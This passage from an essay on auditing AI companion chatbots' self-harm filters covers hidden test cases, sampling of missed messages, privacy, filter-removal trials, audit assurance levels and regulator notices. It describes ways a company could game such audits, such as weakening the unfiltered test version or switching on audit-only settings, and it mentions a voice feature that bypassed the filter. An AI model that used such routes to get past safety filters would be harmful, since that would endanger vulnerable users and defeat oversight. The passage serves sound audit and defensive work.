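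Reviewers can improve these figures by closing flags unread. A reviewer who closes one every two seconds is not reading them, but a slower one might not be either. Some hidden cases should therefore require a response that reviewers can give only after reading the conversation, such as noting that the user mentioned a date.

### Looking for what the filter missed

Hidden tests show how the filter handles messages an auditor thought of. To learn what it misses in real use, someone has to read conversations it didn't flag, which is difficult because there are so many of them.

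In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, the filter catches 80 of the 100 dangerous messages and wrongly flags 999 others. That leaves 98,921 unflagged messages, 20 of them dangerous. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the unflagged messages, they have about an 82% chance of finding none of the 20.

The company might report that it had checked 1,000 unflagged messages and found no misses. That result rules out only miss rates above about 0.3%, and 0.3% of the 98,921 unflagged messages is nearly 300 a day. The company could get the same result even if the filter's true recall were as low as 21%. Reviewers would have to read about 15,000 unflagged messages to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 missed messages.

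Reviewers can find many more misses by sampling messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely. Suppose there are 1,000 such messages, and they include 15 of the 20 misses. A random sample of 200 would contain three misses on average, with about a 96% chance of at least one. Since the sample is a fifth of the group, finding three misses would suggest about 15 in the whole group.

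That approach can't find the other five, which the filter scored as harmless. These may be the most useful to study, because they show what the filter fails to detect at all. A second filter from a different vendor could flag some of them. Reviewers should still read a small random sample in case both filters miss the same things, and they need to see whole conversations.

The company could game this check by choosing which conversations to review or by telling reviewers to give unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. An auditor can draw the sample instead, mix in a few conversations that clinicians have already judged, and see whether the reviewers agree with the clinicians.

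#### The privacy problem

The conversations that most need checking are also the ones users would least want a stranger to read. The UK's data regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data when they use AI, even if it acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). A companion company would still have that duty if it handed the conversations to a vendor's AI.

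Asking users for permission would respect their privacy, but it would distort the sample. Soltes warns about this in employee surveys, where people who have seen violations may be the ones who don't reply. A teenager hiding suicidal thoughts may also be less likely to let a reviewer read her chats.

Removing names from the sampled conversations only partly protects users' privacy, and the company still needs to be able to reach a teenager if a reviewer finds that she is in danger. It could keep the link between conversations and accounts in a separate system that a reviewer can open only in an emergency, and delete the sampled text once reviewers have finished with it.

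Some companies avoid the issue by storing as little as possible. Under zero data retention, a model provider doesn't keep prompts and replies after processing them, though there are exceptions. Under Blanche's memo, prosecutors should examine whether this choice was reasonable, and they will also ask whether the company kept other evidence. Robinson says it's still worth watching how companies that limit retention to comply with privacy laws are treated. The 2024 guidance provides a hint for foreign laws, since it has prosecutors ask the company why it thinks the law required its choice and how it kept its program effective anyway.

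A reasonable compromise is for the companion company to keep a long-term record of each message's score, the threshold at the time, what happened next and when, but not the message itself. That is enough to check waiting times and threshold changes. It doesn't show what the filter missed, so the company would also need to keep a small sample of full conversations for a short time. Hidden test cases invade nobody's privacy, which is a good reason to use them for as much of the checking as possible.

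### Turning the tool off

An auditor can run the removal test on a self-harm filter by switching it off in a private copy of the product. Nobody should run the test on the version real teenagers use.

An auditor could run 300 scripted conversations through a copy of the chatbot with the safety filter on, then again with it off. Each conversation should be run several times in both settings, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Clinicians would judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the filter improved none of the 300 conversations, it probably improves fewer than 1% of conversations like these, and the company would have trouble arguing that it is more than cosmetic.

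This shows whether the filter changes what the chatbot does, which isn't quite the same as whether it protects people. Measuring harm takes far more data. Suppose one user in 10,000 would die by suicide in a year, and the filter would prevent half of those deaths. A trial would need about 470,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few companies have that many users, and no ethics committee would approve leaving one group without protection.

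A company can still compare two versions of its protection. For detection software, Soltes suggests comparing groups that have the system with groups that don't, or the same group before and after the company installs it. A before-and-after comparison is weaker here because the developer may update the model in the same month. The companion company could instead apply a new threshold to randomly chosen users first. If 2% of conversations with people in danger led to a harmful reply under the old threshold and 1% under the new one, about 2,300 such conversations in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

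The easiest way for a company to cheat is to weaken the version it tests without the filter. If it removes the model's own safety instructions from that version, the model will behave badly and the filter will look essential. The auditor has to confirm that the two versions differ only in the filter. It should also decide in advance what counts as a harmful reply, so that the company can't search the results for a measure that makes the filter look good.

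### Launches that didn't happen on time

Executives' promises are poor evidence of commitment. Goldman Sachs said for years that it followed the letter and spirit of the law. When a shareholder sued in 2010, alleging the bank had not lived up to such statements, its lawyers called most of them "puffery". Soltes uses the case to argue that nobody can tell whether such promises are sincere until something tests them.

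Prosecutors may ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal, and an auditor could ask whether safety concerns have ever stopped or changed a product release. A delayed launch is evidence that a company takes those concerns seriously, because the delay costs it money. For example, a company that makes an AI companion could convincingly answer that testers found its new voice feature bypassed the filter, and that it held the feature back for five weeks until the problem was fixed. The auditor could check the testers' report, the original launch date and the results of the later test.

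A company could label an ordinary engineering delay as a safety decision. Comparing dates can help an auditor spot this, because a finding dated after the delay can't have caused it. A lack of delayed launches doesn't prove neglect, particularly at a small company that releases two features a year. In that case, the auditor should check what the company did about each serious finding. If testers reported eleven serious problems and every launch went ahead on schedule, the company should be able to show when it fixed them.

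### How much confidence an audit deserves

One auditor might carry out all seven checks and another might only read the policies, but the customers of both could advertise that they had passed an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels so that outsiders can tell such audits apart. The plan is meant for developers of the most capable models, although it includes self-harm among the risks to examine.

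At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

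By this scale, an auditor who sends hidden test cases from outside would learn a lot about the companion app but little about the company. Examining threshold records and reviewers' queues and interviewing staff would bring the audit closer to level 2. Even then, the auditor probably couldn't rule out a second set of settings that the company switches on for audits. The auditor should state this limit on the certificate, because a parent would otherwise assume the auditor had checked for such settings.

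Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would expire when any of those assumptions stopped being true. A March result on the companion's filter would lapse in April if the vendor upgraded the classifier, or in May if the company switched to a different model. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, combined with automatic monitoring of settings and new reviews after major changes. This combination would suit a filter much better than a yearly certificate.

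Several contributors work for organizations, such as the certifier AIUC, that could gain from more demand for audits. But they acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want an official body to inspect the auditors.

Banks already face similar checks. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for judging how banks use AI, according to *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (Jaeger, 2026). The OCC (2026) lists sixteen components for its examiners, including vendor risk, performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge, so an examiner can look at a bought tool and the bank's use of it together. A framework doesn't by itself guarantee that a bank will act on examiners' warnings, which TD Bank ignored for years.

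Companion chatbot makers have no such examiners, but a regulator can start checking without them. Australia's eSafety has already required companion services to explain their safety practices in writing. A regulator could use a similar notice to ask how much of the product the filter covers, when the threshold last changed and who approved it, and how long the slowest tenth of flags waited for review. A five-person start-up should be able to answer within days, and a failure to answer would also be useful information for the regulator.

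Hidden tests need more preparation because a company's terms of service may forbid fake accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. With that protection, a regulator could send the same new set of conversations to every companion app in one week and publish how many times each app offered help.
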